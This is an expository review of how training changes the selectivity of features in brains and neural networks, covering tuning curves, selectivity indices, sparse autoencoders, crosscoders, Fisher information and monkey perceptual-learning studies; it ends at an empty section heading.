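# How training objectives and fine-tuning change the selectivity of learned features

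## What feature selectivity means and how it is measured

A neuron in a brain, or a feature inside an artificial neural network, is selective when it responds to few things. For example, a cell that fires for vertical edges and stays almost silent for tilted ones is much more selective than a cell that fires for edges at any angle. Neuroscientists have measured selectivity for decades, and researchers who study the insides of AI systems have adopted the idea and some of the formulas. Researchers disagree about whether training on a task makes features respond to fewer things, makes them respond to more, or leaves their range unchanged. This matters in practice for language models, the networks that predict and write text, because developers train them in several stages. If someone works out what a feature stands for before the last stage, they need to know whether that description still fits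 afterwards.

Training could make features more selective or less selective. Someone who learns to tell two species of warbler apart learns to ignore the branch and the light, so one might expect the brain cells involved to respond to fewer things than before. But a skill that carries over to new cases needs features that cover more of them. A language model trained to refuse help with poisons has to recognize the request in Portuguese as well as in English, and in the middle of a short story. A feature that covers all of these responds to a wider range of inputs than one tied to a single phrasing.

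Hoffman and Logothetis (2008) review how brains learn to recognise things in *Cortical mechanisms of sensory learning and object recognition*. They treat discrimination and generalization as complementary parts of the same process. They say experimenters most often report that cells' responses sharpen after perceptual learning, but they also describe exceptions. For example, cells that respond to faces had broader tuning than cells that respond to other objects, yet separated individual faces better, though that finding rests on only 14 cells. They also warn that nearly all such studies compare responses to trained and untrained stimuli instead of following the same cells through learning, so a pre-existing difference can be mistaken for an effect of training.

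### Tuning curves

The standard way to describe a neuron's selectivity is with a tuning curve, which *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) defines as a plot of the neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. For example, an experimenter shows an animal an edge at a series of angles, counts the spikes at each angle over many repeats, and plots the averages. For many cells in V1, the primary visual cortex, the curve is bell-shaped. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) compares such a neuron to a radio tuned to one station. If the curve is flat, the neuron is not tuned, and its response carries no information about the angle.

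A simple formula for the bell is

r(θ) = b + a · exp(−(θ − p)² / 2w²)

where r is the average response to a stimulus at angle θ. The preferred stimulus p is the angle at which the curve peaks. The height a is how far the peak rises above the floor b, and w sets the width. *Response Properties of Interneurons and Pyramidal Neurons in Macaque MSTd and VPS*, a study of cells that respond to an animal's own motion, fits a close relative of this curve with the same four numbers.

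The measured width of a tuning curve depends on how width is defined. *Laminar Subnetworks of Response Suppression in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* first subtracts the response measured 90° away from the preferred angle, then finds the two points where the remaining curve falls to half its peak, and takes half the distance between them. It also reports the response at 90° divided by the response at the peak. This ratio can change while the width does not. Suppose a cell gives 20 spikes per second at its peak and 8 at 90° from the preferred angle, and training lowers its response by 6 at every angle. The ratio drops from 0.40 to 0.14, which looks like a large gain in selectivity, but the width stays the same because a uniform drop cancels out in the subtraction.

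The remaining quantity is slope. The curve is level at its peak, so a small change of angle there hardly changes the response. It is steepest at a distance w from the peak, where the response changes by about 0.61 × a/w per degree. A taller curve is therefore steeper than a shorter one of the same width. The flanks are best for telling two nearly identical angles apart, as *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* explains, while the peak is best for detecting that the preferred stimulus is present. Slope also enters Fisher information, a measure of how finely a population of neurons separates similar stimuli.

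### An index for artificial units

An artificial network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. A network that sorts photographs deals in classes such as dogs and trucks, which have no natural order, so there is no axis along which to measure a width. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, therefore adapted an index from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over all test images of each class, pick out the class with the highest average, and compute

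selectivity = (highest class mean − mean of the others) / (highest class mean + mean of the others)

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit active for only one class scores 1. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses the same index but adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero when a unit never responds.

Here is a unit with invented responses to four classes, before and after some training.

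| | Dog | Cat | Car | Truck | Mean of the other three | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | (8 − 4) / (8 + 4) = 0.33 |
| After | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.60 |

The index nearly doubles only because the responses to everything else get weaker; the response to dogs stays the same. Real neurons often behave this way. Hoffman and Logothetis report that in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that handles objects and faces, sharpening comes mainly from a drop in the response to less preferred images, with little or no increase in the response to the most preferred one.

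A higher index does not always mean a more informative unit. In the first row of the table, the four responses all differ, so a single reading of the unit identifies the class if the noise is small. A unit with responses of 8, 0, 0 and 0 scores a perfect 1 but does not help distinguish a cat from a truck. Morcos and colleagues noted this limit and repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's response carries about all the classes.

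Another weakness of the index is that it uses averages, which hide the spread of responses. A unit might respond with 80 to one dog photograph in ten and with 0 to every other image, dogs included. Its mean is 8 for dogs and 0 for the rest, so its index is 1, even though it misses nine dogs in ten. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found a similar problem when they ran 721,536 correctly classified photographs through AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier. The units that looked most selective had a poor hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both. Precision, another popular measure, was also misleading. It is the share of the 60 images that activate a unit most that belong to one class, so a unit with 50 lamps among its top 60 scores 0.83 regardless of how it responds to the other images. Gale and colleagues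 prefer informedness, a measure from signal detection that adds the share of the class that the unit catches to the share of other images that it correctly leaves out, then subtracts 1. The hypothetical dog unit scores 0.1 + 1 − 1, or 0.1.

A reader told only that units became "more selective" needs to know which formula was used, because the dog unit is perfect by one reasonable standard and close to useless by another.

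### Units, features and superposition

The measurements so far have been of single neurons or units. This is awkward in language models because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, say Korean text and tax forms. A monosemantic unit responds to only one concept. Researchers therefore distinguish units from features. A feature is a direction in a layer's activation space that represents some property of the input, and it may or may not align with a single unit.

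The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap, so most features are mixtures of several neurons. For example, a layer with two units can represent three features if feature A is the pattern (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and C is (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to A and C, and the second to B and C, so both are polysemantic, and C has no unit of its own. The overlap also causes interference. An input that contains only A still registers at 0.7 on the direction for C, and an input that contains both A and B looks like a strong C. The arrangement works as long as the features seldom occur together.

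Because of superposition, a change in a unit's selectivity during training does not necessarily mean that any feature's selectivity has changed. If training rotates feature C until it lines up with the first unit, that unit's selectivity changes even though C still responds to exactly the same inputs. A feature can also become more selective while the units that share it continue to respond to many other inputs.

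### Sparse autoencoders and what researchers count with them

To get at features directly, researchers train a second, much smaller network on the activations of the first. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes the activations at one layer and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each by a fixed direction d and adds up the results:

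x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training pushes the sum towards x and penalises large or numerous feature activations. Some versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each input. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the general approach to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, and dates its use on models with billions of parameters to the middle of 2024.

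The features an SAE finds depend partly on how it was built. Two SAEs trained on the same data share only about 30% of their features, according to work cited in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026). The safest way to compare a model before and after training is therefore to train one SAE on either version and apply it to both.

The simplest measure of selectivity is how often a feature fires, meaning the share of inputs on which its activation is above zero. A feature that fires on one word in ten thousand is narrow by this measure, but the words it fires on may have nothing in common.

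Another measure, called L0, is the number of features that fire at once on a single input. Researchers often treat a fall in L0 as evidence that a model's activity has become sparser. L0 can show such a change only if the dictionary lets the number of active features vary, and a TopK dictionary fixes that number. For example, the TopK SAE that Chen and colleagues used on a small Qwen model had 32,768 features and kept 50 for every input, so L0 was exactly 50.0 in all 20 of their readings, which covered the original model and six versions of it with further training.

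The last quantity is how unequally the activity is spread over the features, and for this researchers borrow the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. Hurley and Rickard's *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) sets out six properties that a measure of sparsity ought to have and finds that, of the common candidates, only the Gini coefficient satisfies all of them. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives the form used for network activations. Sort n values from smallest to largest, multiply the smallest by n, the next by n − 1 and so on down to 1 for the largest, and call the total S. If T is the plain sum of the values, then

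G = 1 + 1/n − 2S / (nT)

If four features are equally active, with activities of 1, 1, 1 and 1, their Gini coefficient is 0. If one feature has all the activity, as in 0, 0, 0 and 4, the coefficient is 0.75, the highest value possible for four features. Chen and colleagues compute one Gini coefficient over how often each feature fires and another over the features' average activations, and one can change without the other.

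### Crosscoders and the decoder-norm share

An SAE trained on one model may miss features that are new in another, a problem that crosscoders can avoid. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders to follow features across the layers of a single model, then also applied them to pairs of models. For a pair, the crosscoder encodes both models' activations on the same text into a single set of feature activations, then reconstructs each model's activations from that set with a separate decoder. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to successive snapshots of one model during training.

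Every crosscoder feature has two decoder directions, one per model, and the length, or norm, of each shows how much the feature contributes to reconstructing that model's activations. The usual summary is the decoder-norm share, which *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) defines as one model's decoder norm divided by the sum of both. If a feature's decoder norm is 0.2 for the original model and 1.0 for the fine-tuned one, the fine-tuned model's share is 1.0 / 1.2, or 0.83. Equal norms give a share of 0.5, which indicates a shared feature. A share close to 1 indicates a model-specific feature, which the crosscoder uses for the fine-tuned model and hardly at all for the original.

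However, published cut-offs do not all use the same measure. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) divide the difference between the two norms by the larger norm, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. The feature just described scores 0.90 on this scale, the lowest score at which they call a feature "chat-only".

When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the shares fell into three clear clusters. Both models used most of the features, and each had between four and five thousand of its own. The share shows which model uses a feature but doesn't measure how selective the feature is, so the features found only in the fine-tuned model are not necessarily specialised.

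Features specific to one model can be less selective for a concept than features shared between models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. They suspect the crosscoder more than the models. A shared feature reduces the error for two models at once, so when the dictionary has limited room, a model-specific feature has to respond to more contexts to be as useful. To correct for this, they required about 10,000 of some 250,000 features to be shared and let these fire more freely. The model-specific features then fired less often and mostly stood for one concept each, which supports their suspicion because the models hadn't changed. They describe the work as preliminary, and crosscoders have other artefacts that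 can make a feature look specific to one model when both have it.

A more basic obstacle to using a crosscoder as evidence of sharpening is that both models share one list of feature activations. Each feature fires on the same inputs in both models by construction, so the crosscoder cannot show it narrowing from one model to the other. A feature that did narrow might instead appear as two features, one specific to each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues discuss a case like this, in which fine-tuning ties a feature for refusing requests to particular contexts in the user's message. In artificial data, they found that features that seldom fired together in the two models were learned as model-specific, in nearly equal numbers for each model.

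### The stages of training

Language models acquire their features in stages. The first stage, pretraining, takes most of the computing power. The network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training a model on examples of the output they want, such as a request followed by a good reply. The objective is still to predict the text, but the material is much narrower, and sometimes there is very little of it. Chen and colleagues, for example, used 900 examples of calls to software functions.

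Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better. An older method trains a separate reward model on those judgements, then trains the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It adjusts the language model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, while keeping the model close to a reference copy. Nothing in this objective requires any feature to become narrower, though training on the contrast between two answers might favour features that separate good answers from bad ones.

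In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model or an automatic test, such as checking whether a sum is right. PPO and GRPO are common algorithms for updating the model this way.

The order of training stages affects how the experiments should be interpreted. Tulu 3, a publicly documented model family, starts from a base model and goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, so comparing its base model with its DPO version also captures the effects of SFT. Chen and colleagues instead apply each kind of training separately to the same small base model. Minder and colleagues expect fine-tuning to cause changes of limited scope because it uses far less computation than pretraining. That is a reasonable guess about the size of the changes, but their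 direction remains an open question.

### Five claims behind the word "sharper"

The claim that training sharpens a representation can mean any of five things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

Greater selectivity most literally means narrower tuning, where the bell curve contracts or the feature fires on a smaller range of inputs. It can also mean a steeper slope at the trained stimulus, but narrowing the curve can reduce that slope. If a neuron has a height of 20 spikes per second and a w of 20°, and the animal practises on an angle 20° from the neuron's preferred one, the response at the practised angle changes by 0.61 spikes per second for each degree. Halving w makes the steepest part of the curve twice as steep but moves it to 10° from the peak, and the slope at the practised angle falls to 0.54. Doubling the height without changing w would raise that slope to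 1.21.

The third possibility is that responses become less variable. A tuning curve doesn't show this change because it plots only averages. Suppose a neuron fires 12 spikes on average to one stimulus and 10 to another, with a standard deviation of 4. The averages are half a standard deviation apart. If the standard deviation falls to 2, they are one standard deviation apart, but the tuning curve is the same. Hoffman and Logothetis list more consistent firing among the ways learning might help. In artificial networks, variability has to mean the scatter across different inputs of one kind, because running the same text twice through the same model gives the same activations apart from rounding.

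"Sharper" may also mean that a unit responds to fewer concepts. For example, a unit that responded to both Korean text and tax forms might stop responding to tax forms. The number of concepts a unit represents is largely separate from how broad they are. A feature for all legal language represents one concept but still fires on a lot of text. A unit could also keep both of its concepts but respond only to the clearest examples of each, which would make it narrower but no less polysemantic.

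Finally, a model's activity may become concentrated in fewer features. Concentration is a property of the whole population of features, and it can increase because one feature has become less selective. Suppose four features each fire on 10% of inputs, so the Gini coefficient of their firing rates is 0. If one of them broadens until it fires on 70% of inputs and the other three stay the same, the coefficient rises to 0.45.

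## When narrower tuning carries more information

Narrower tuning can help a single neuron separate similar stimuli, because the sides of its tuning curve become steeper. But a brain reads many neurons at once, and if all their curves become narrower, fewer neurons respond to any one stimulus. Theorists calculate how the population's Fisher information changes with tuning width to find out whether the population gains or loses information.

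### Fisher information for independent neurons

Fisher information weighs the slope of a neuron's tuning curve, f′(θ), against the chance variation in its spike count from trial to trial. Many models assume Poisson counts, whose variance equals their mean, f(θ). The neuron's Fisher information is then the squared slope divided by the mean. Kriegeskorte and Wei note that the contributions of single neurons add up if their noise is independent, meaning that one neuron's chance deviation on a trial tells us nothing about another's. For a whole population this gives

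J(θ) = Σ f′ᵢ(θ)² / fᵢ(θ)

where i runs over the neurons. The variance of an unbiased estimate of the angle cannot be smaller than 1/J. The smallest difference that an ideal observer can detect therefore shrinks as 1/√J, and halving it takes four times the information.

If the earlier neuron, with a peak of 20 spikes and a width w of 20°, is silent far from its preferred angle, it fires 12.1 spikes on average at its steepest point, where the slope is 0.61 spikes per degree. Its information there is about 0.03 per squared degree, so an estimate based on this neuron alone has a standard deviation of nearly 6°. With a hundred independent copies, the standard deviation falls to about 0.6°. The neuron is a little more informative at 28° from its peak, where the slope is lower but the noise has fallen even more.

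### Why the number of dimensions matters

*Neuronal Tuning* (Zhang and Sejnowski, 1999) showed that the effect of tuning width depends on how many properties, or dimensions, of the stimulus the neurons encode. A neuron encodes one dimension if it responds only to the orientation of a moving bar, and three if the bar's thickness and speed also affect its response.

The result is easiest to derive for Gaussian tuning. Suppose the neurons' preferred stimuli cover the stimulus space evenly, with ρ neurons per unit of space, and all neurons have the same height A and the same width w in each of D dimensions. Let x be the difference between the stimulus and a neuron's preferred stimulus, and x₁ the part of it along the dimension of interest. The neuron's mean response is A · exp(−|x|² / 2w²), and its slope along that dimension is x₁/w² times the response. Squaring the slope and dividing by the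 mean gives the information from one neuron:

A · (x₁² / w⁴) · exp(−|x|² / 2w²)

With many neurons, the sum over the population becomes ρ times the integral of this expression over all x. The integral of the Gaussian alone is (2π)^(D/2) · w^D, and the average of x₁² under it is w². The total is therefore

J₁ = (2π)^(D/2) · ρ · A · w^(D−2)

The exponent D − 2 comes from two opposing effects, which Wilke and Eurich (1999), in *What Does a Neuron Talk About?*, describe separately. Each active neuron carries information in proportion to 1/w², so narrowing makes it more informative. The number of active neurons is proportional to w^D, so narrowing also leaves fewer of them. If every width is halved, the quantities change by these factors:

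| Dimensions | Information per active neuron | Active neurons | Total information | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 4 | × 1/2 | × 2 | × 0.71 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 1/4 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 3 | × 4 | × 1/8 | × 1/2 | × 1.41 |

In one dimension, with one neuron per degree and a peak of 20 spikes, halving the tuning width from 20° to 10° raises the information from 2.5 to 5.0 per squared degree. In three dimensions, the same change would halve the population's information. Zhang and Sejnowski derived this scaling rule for any shape of tuning curve and any distribution of spike counts, and it also holds for some correlated noise.

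However, training can narrow a neuron's tuning in some dimensions and not others. Wilke and Eurich gave each dimension i its own tuning width wᵢ. With three dimensions, information about the first is then proportional to w₂w₃/w₁. Halving w₁ alone doubles the information about the first dimension and halves it for each of the other two. The doubling holds for any number of dimensions. The loss in the last row of the table comes from narrowing the dimensions that the task doesn't use.

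To encode one property as accurately as possible, neurons should be narrowly tuned to that property and broadly tuned to the others. This makes it harder to say whether a neuron has become more selective. Suppose training halves each neuron's tuning width for orientation and doubles it for speed. Each neuron still responds to the same share of all stimuli, but the population's information about orientation rises fourfold. An experimenter who measured only orientation would report sharper tuning and miss the broadening for speed.

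### Gaps and spike budgets

Taken literally, the formula for one dimension implies that infinitely narrow tuning is best. *Jointly efficient encoding and decoding in neural populations* calls this a pathological solution, which arises because the derivation assumes that the tuning curves always overlap. Once the curves are too narrow to cover the space between neighbouring preferred stimuli, some stimuli excite almost no neurons. *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes* (2020) explains why the average of the Fisher information J does not reflect this problem. The error depends on the average of 1/J, which can be large even when the average of J is high. If J is 2 for every stimulus, the average of 1/J is 0.5. If J is 3.9 for half the stimuli and 0.1 for the rest, its average is still 2, but the average of 1/J is about 5.1.

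The derivation also holds the peak response fixed, so narrower tuning means fewer spikes overall. An energy-limited brain might instead keep the total number of spikes constant by making narrower curves taller. If the population fires λ spikes on average, the formula becomes J₁ = λ/w², so halving the width quadruples the information in any number of dimensions. Grabska-Barwińska and Pillow compared the two cases in one dimension, using the actual squared error, in *Optimal prior-dependent neural population codes under shared input noise*. With a fixed total number of spikes, the best curves were the narrowest that still covered the range. With a fixed number of neurons and a fixed peak, the best width was well above zero, and it grew when neurons had less time to fire or stimuli came from a wider range.

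### Correlated noise

Assuming that noise is independent across neurons makes small populations look implausibly precise. Grabska-Barwińska and Pillow calculate that 220 independent Poisson neurons, whose tuning curves peak at 10 spikes and have a full width of 60° at half height, could match the human orientation threshold of about 1°. The visual cortex has vastly more neurons, yet the human threshold is no lower, perhaps partly because neurons share inputs, so their responses tend to fluctuate together.

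Linear Fisher information takes these correlations into account:

J = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

Here f′ is the list of the neurons' slopes, and Σ is the covariance matrix, with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, describe J as the precision of the best linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of the responses. If the neurons are independent and Poisson, Σ has their mean responses on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the expression reduces to the earlier sum.

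Two neurons are enough to show how correlation can cancel the benefit of steeper tuning. Let both have slope g and variance v, and let c be the correlation between their noise. Then

J = 2g² / (v(1 + c))

Suppose that before training g is 1 spike per degree, v is 10 and c is 0, so J is 0.2. Training then makes both curves 20% steeper but raises the correlation c to 0.44. J is now 2 × 1.44 / (10 × 1.44), which is still 0.2. An experimenter who recorded the neurons one at a time would miss the correlation and calculate J as 0.288, an apparent gain of 44%.

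The same correlation helps if the slopes have opposite signs. A change of angle then moves the two responses in opposite directions, while the shared noise moves them in the same direction, so a decoder can remove much of the noise by subtracting one response from the other. The denominator becomes v(1 − c), and J rises to 0.51. Averbeck, Latham and Pouget conclude more generally in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation* that one cannot tell how much information a pair of neurons carries from their separate responses.

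In a large population, much weaker correlations matter. For a hundred neurons with equal slopes, a correlation of only 0.0044 between every pair cancels the same 20% gain in slope. Averbeck and colleagues illustrate this with a model of bell-shaped tuning in which correlations are at most 0.1. These correlations change the information in a pair of neurons by less than 1%, but they cut the information in a population of a few thousand by a factor of almost 25.

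Researchers still disagree about how much shared noise limits the information in real neural populations. Earlier studies had concluded that information levels off as the number of neurons grows. Moosavi and colleagues analysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of five mice, which passively watched gratings at angles between 43° and 47°. They found that the strongest shared fluctuations do not align closely enough with the signal to impose such a limit. In one mouse, they estimate that information grows roughly as the square root of the number of neurons. Shared noise therefore removes much of the information that extra neurons could add, even if it never stops the total from growing.

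### How a circuit sharpens its tuning

Changing a neuron's tuning means changing its connections, which also determine the noise it shares with its neighbours. Seriès, Latham and Pouget (2004) examined this in two simulated circuits with 1,260 spiking neurons in the primary visual cortex. The neurons receive input from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the cortex. In one circuit, this input is narrowly tuned, with a half-width of 19.3°, and the cortex changes the width only slightly. In the other, the input has a half-width of 40.2°, and connections between the cortical neurons sharpen the tuning.

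The two circuits had almost the same tuning, with half-widths of 18.1° and 17.8°, and similar variability in their spike counts. But the circuit that did not sharpen its input carried 5.88 units of information per squared degree and had a discrimination threshold of 0.56°, while the one that did carried 0.88 units and had a threshold of 1.43°. The broad and narrow inputs contained about the same amount of information, so the sharpening circuit lost information inside the cortex.

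Connections between cortical neurons can only process a signal that has already arrived, so they cannot add information about the stimulus. In these simulations they also created correlations that removed much of it. The loss persisted when Seriès and colleagues varied the strength of the connections, but it largely disappeared when they gave the sharpening circuit a narrow input, so their result concerns one way of sharpening a broad input. They leave open that training could sharpen tuning by changing the connections into the cortex, which could increase information.

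The benefit of sharper tuning also depends on how many neurons the decoder uses. *The Influence of Mexican Hat Recurrent Connectivity on Noise Correlations* reports simulations in which sharpening by connections within the cortex helped when the decoder used only some of the neurons, but noise correlations eliminated the advantage as it used more. In the model in *Learning what matters*, a learning rule that produced sharper tuning gave slightly less Fisher information than a control with wider tuning curves, about 36,000 versus 38,000 with uniform inputs.

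### Learning with little change in tuning

If correlations can cancel the benefit of sharper tuning, changing them could also improve discrimination while the tuning curves stay almost the same. Bejjanki and colleagues (2011) modeled this effect in perceptual learning, the gradual improvement that comes with practice on a sensory task. Their simulated cortex had 256 neurons, and the task was to decide whether a striped patch hidden in visual noise tilted 12° left or right. To mimic training, they adjusted the spatial pattern of connections from the geniculate nucleus to the cortex to match the stimulus more closely. They kept the weights of the final decision stage fixed, so any improvement had to come from the sensory neurons.

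In Bejjanki and colleagues' model, discrimination improved by a nearly constant factor at every level of visual noise, as it does in people who practise the task. The tuning curves became only slightly taller and narrower, and the researchers attribute 70% of the gain in information to changes in correlations. With other settings, the curves sharpened clearly but discrimination did not improve, or discrimination improved without sharpening. In one version, discrimination improved while the tuning curves became lower.

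These simulations show that sharpening is neither necessary nor sufficient for better discrimination, but not which changes occur in a real brain. Correlations weakened in the main model, but Liu, Pletenev and colleagues found in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) that information-limiting correlations grew as two monkeys learned. Small samples can also mislead. In the version of the model with lower tuning curves, the full set of 256 neurons carried more information after training, but a random sample of 32 seemed to carry less.

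### What the best width depends on

The best tuning width also depends on what the animal needs to do. In rabbits, the retinal cells that detect the direction of motion prefer only four directions, so narrow tuning would leave gaps between them. In *Direction-selective retinal ganglion cells encode motion direction uniformly*, Paris, Hubert and colleagues (2026) simulated narrower and wider versions of the tuning curves measured from 82 such cells, whose average full width at half height was 103°. They combined the cells into 648 groups of four, with one cell for each preferred direction.

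For most groups, the width that gave the most information on average was much narrower than the real one. At their real widths, the groups carried a median of 0.43 bits less than at that optimum. For the worst-encoded direction, the median shortfall from the best achievable result was smaller, at 0.18 bits. An animal that has to notice movement from any side may do better with broad tuning, even if its average accuracy is somewhat lower. But in about half the groups, narrower curves would have improved the encoding of even the worst-encoded direction.

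Pouget et al. (1999), in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, conclude that neither narrow nor wide tuning is better in general, because the answer depends on the covariance of the noise. The theory still predicts that practice at separating two similar angles should favour steeper responses around those angles, and narrower tuning for orientation if the remaining neurons still cover the range and shared noise does not cancel the gain. The same practice gives no reason to narrow tuning for colour or speed, and broader tuning for those properties could help. If a task requires accuracy about three properties at once, narrowing tuning for all three would worsen performance unless the neurons also fired more strongly.

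## What training does to neurons in the visual cortex of animals

Experimenters have recorded from neurons in trained animals, mostly monkeys, to test whether practice makes tuning curves steeper or narrower. In a monkey's visual cortex, signals from the eye reach V1 first, then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex. V4 is a middle stage that is important for perceiving shape.

A neuron in the early stages of the visual cortex responds only to stimuli within one small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. Experimenters can therefore train an animal with stimuli in one place, then compare the neurons that cover that place with those that cover the matching place on the other side of the visual field. Other experimenters compare trained animals with untrained ones. In both cases, they usually compare different neurons rather than follow the same ones through learning.

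### Orientation training in monkeys

Schoups and colleagues (2001) trained monkeys to identify an orientation, then compared trained and untrained neurons in V1. Tuning curves were steeper at the practised orientation, but only in the trained neurons most likely to signal it. The curves had not changed at unpractised orientations. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2016) describe this result as a sharpening of orientation tuning in *Neuronal basis of perceptual learning in striate cortex*, but a steeper slope at one angle need not mean a narrower curve.

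Ghose, Yang and Maunsell (2002), in *Physiological correlates of perceptual learning in monkey V1 and V2*, found no change in either area that could explain the learning. They trained monkeys for more than six months to discriminate orientations, always at one place in the visual field and around one orientation. By the end, the monkeys could detect much smaller differences than untrained monkeys or humans can. Yet the V1 and V2 neurons that covered the trained place were almost the same as those that covered a place in the opposite half of the visual field. The one notable difference was that slightly fewer neurons in the trained regions preferred orientations near the trained one, so V1 as a whole responded a little less to it, contrary to what one might expect. Models of how the brain might combine these signals suggested that a later stage had learned to weight the unaltered responses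 to suit the task.

The evidence for narrower tuning is better in V4. Yang and Maunsell (2004) compared V4 neurons at the trained location with neurons on the untrained side after similar training. The trained neurons responded more strongly and had narrower tuning curves, according to the review *How perceptual learning rewires brain connectivity*. Both changes make a tuning curve steeper. If a curve becomes 10% taller and 10% narrower, its steepest slope rises by 22%. Raiguel and colleagues (2006) also found changes in V4 after orientation training that were larger than those in V1. Adab, Popivanov and colleagues (2014), summarizing this early work in *Perceptual Learning of Simple Stimuli Modifies Stimulus Representations*, also call the effects in V1 smaller and less consistent.

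Studies of V1 may disagree partly because researchers counted different neurons. A fine discrimination depends mostly on neurons whose tuning curves have a flank at the trained orientation. If one neuron in six is of this kind and the slopes of these neurons' tuning curves rise by 30%, the average slope over all neurons rises by only 5%, which is easy to miss. Electrode depth matters too. The review *Inhibitory interneurons in visual cortical plasticity* notes that orientation training in monkeys changed tuning in the layers of V1 where pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons, predominate, but not in layer 4, where input from the eye arrives. A sample with many layer 4 neurons would therefore dilute the effect.

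Ghose and colleagues' control comparison, between the two sides of the brain, could also have missed a change that training caused on both sides. Such a change is possible because the monkeys' improvement was specific to the trained orientation but depended little on where in the visual field the stimulus appeared.

In some tasks, learning affects V1 most strongly while the animal performs the task, so recordings made during passive viewing may capture only part of the effect. The animal's activity during recording seems less likely to explain the conflicting findings on orientation, because the tasks were similar and some training effects elsewhere in the visual cortex persist when the animal is attending to something else or is unconscious.

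The results of the two V1 studies are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, most V1 neurons were similar with and without training. The studies don't settle whether tuning curves became steeper in a small group of neurons whose tuning suited the task, or whether that change would be enough to explain what the monkeys learned.

### Contrast tuning in V4 and V1

A different task allows a more direct comparison of V1 and V4. In *Perceptual learning of fine contrast discrimination changes neuronal tuning and population coding* (2018), Sanayei, Chen and colleagues trained two monkeys to judge contrast, the difference between the light and dark parts of a pattern. On each trial, the monkey saw a sample with a contrast of 30%, then a test pattern with a contrast between 10% and 60%, and reported whether the test contrast was higher or lower. Electrodes implanted in V4 recorded activity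 throughout training, for 21 days in one monkey and 25 in the other. They analyzed 29 channels (small clusters of neurons, each near one electrode) in the first monkey and 20 in the second.

A neuron's response usually rises with contrast and then levels off. Sanayei and colleagues fitted this rise with the Naka–Rushton function, which has the form

r(c) = b + R · cⁿ / (cⁿ + C₅₀ⁿ)

where c is the contrast, b is the lowest response, R is the range of the response, and n controls how abruptly it rises. C₅₀ is the contrast at which the response has risen halfway. A curve of this shape has no peak and therefore no width, so training cannot narrow it in the way it can narrow a curve for orientation. Training can still make it steeper at 30%, where the monkey has to decide, by moving C₅₀ towards that value. Suppose a neuron has a range of 50 spikes per second and an n of 2. If its C₅₀ is either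 15% or 60%, its response around the boundary changes by 0.53 spikes per second for each percentage point of contrast. If its C₅₀ is 30%, the response changes by 0.83.

In both monkeys, the slope at 30% increased with training. The evidence that the whole curve shifted is less consistent. C₅₀ moved significantly towards 30% in the second monkey but not in the first. A related measure, the test contrast that drives a channel as strongly as the sample does, moved towards 30% in both. The difference between the lowest and highest responses showed no consistent change, so the channels did not simply become more active. Their tuning for orientation and the fineness of the pattern stayed the same, and a control analysis indicated that changes in spatial attention did not produce the effect.

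The same laboratory then moved the stimuli to a part of the visual field covered by electrodes in V1, and trained the same two monkeys on a close variant of the task. Their performance dropped at the new location and recovered with practice, but V1 did not show the pattern seen in V4, and its tuning at the boundary did not visibly improve. The researchers measured how well each channel's activity separated the test from the sample. In the first monkey, with 15 usable channels, the curve for this measure did not change systematically. In the second, with 25, it became shallower at 30%, the opposite of the change in V4. The monkeys had practised the task for weeks before the V1 recordings began, which may have reduced any further change.

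### Shifts in the preferred stimulus

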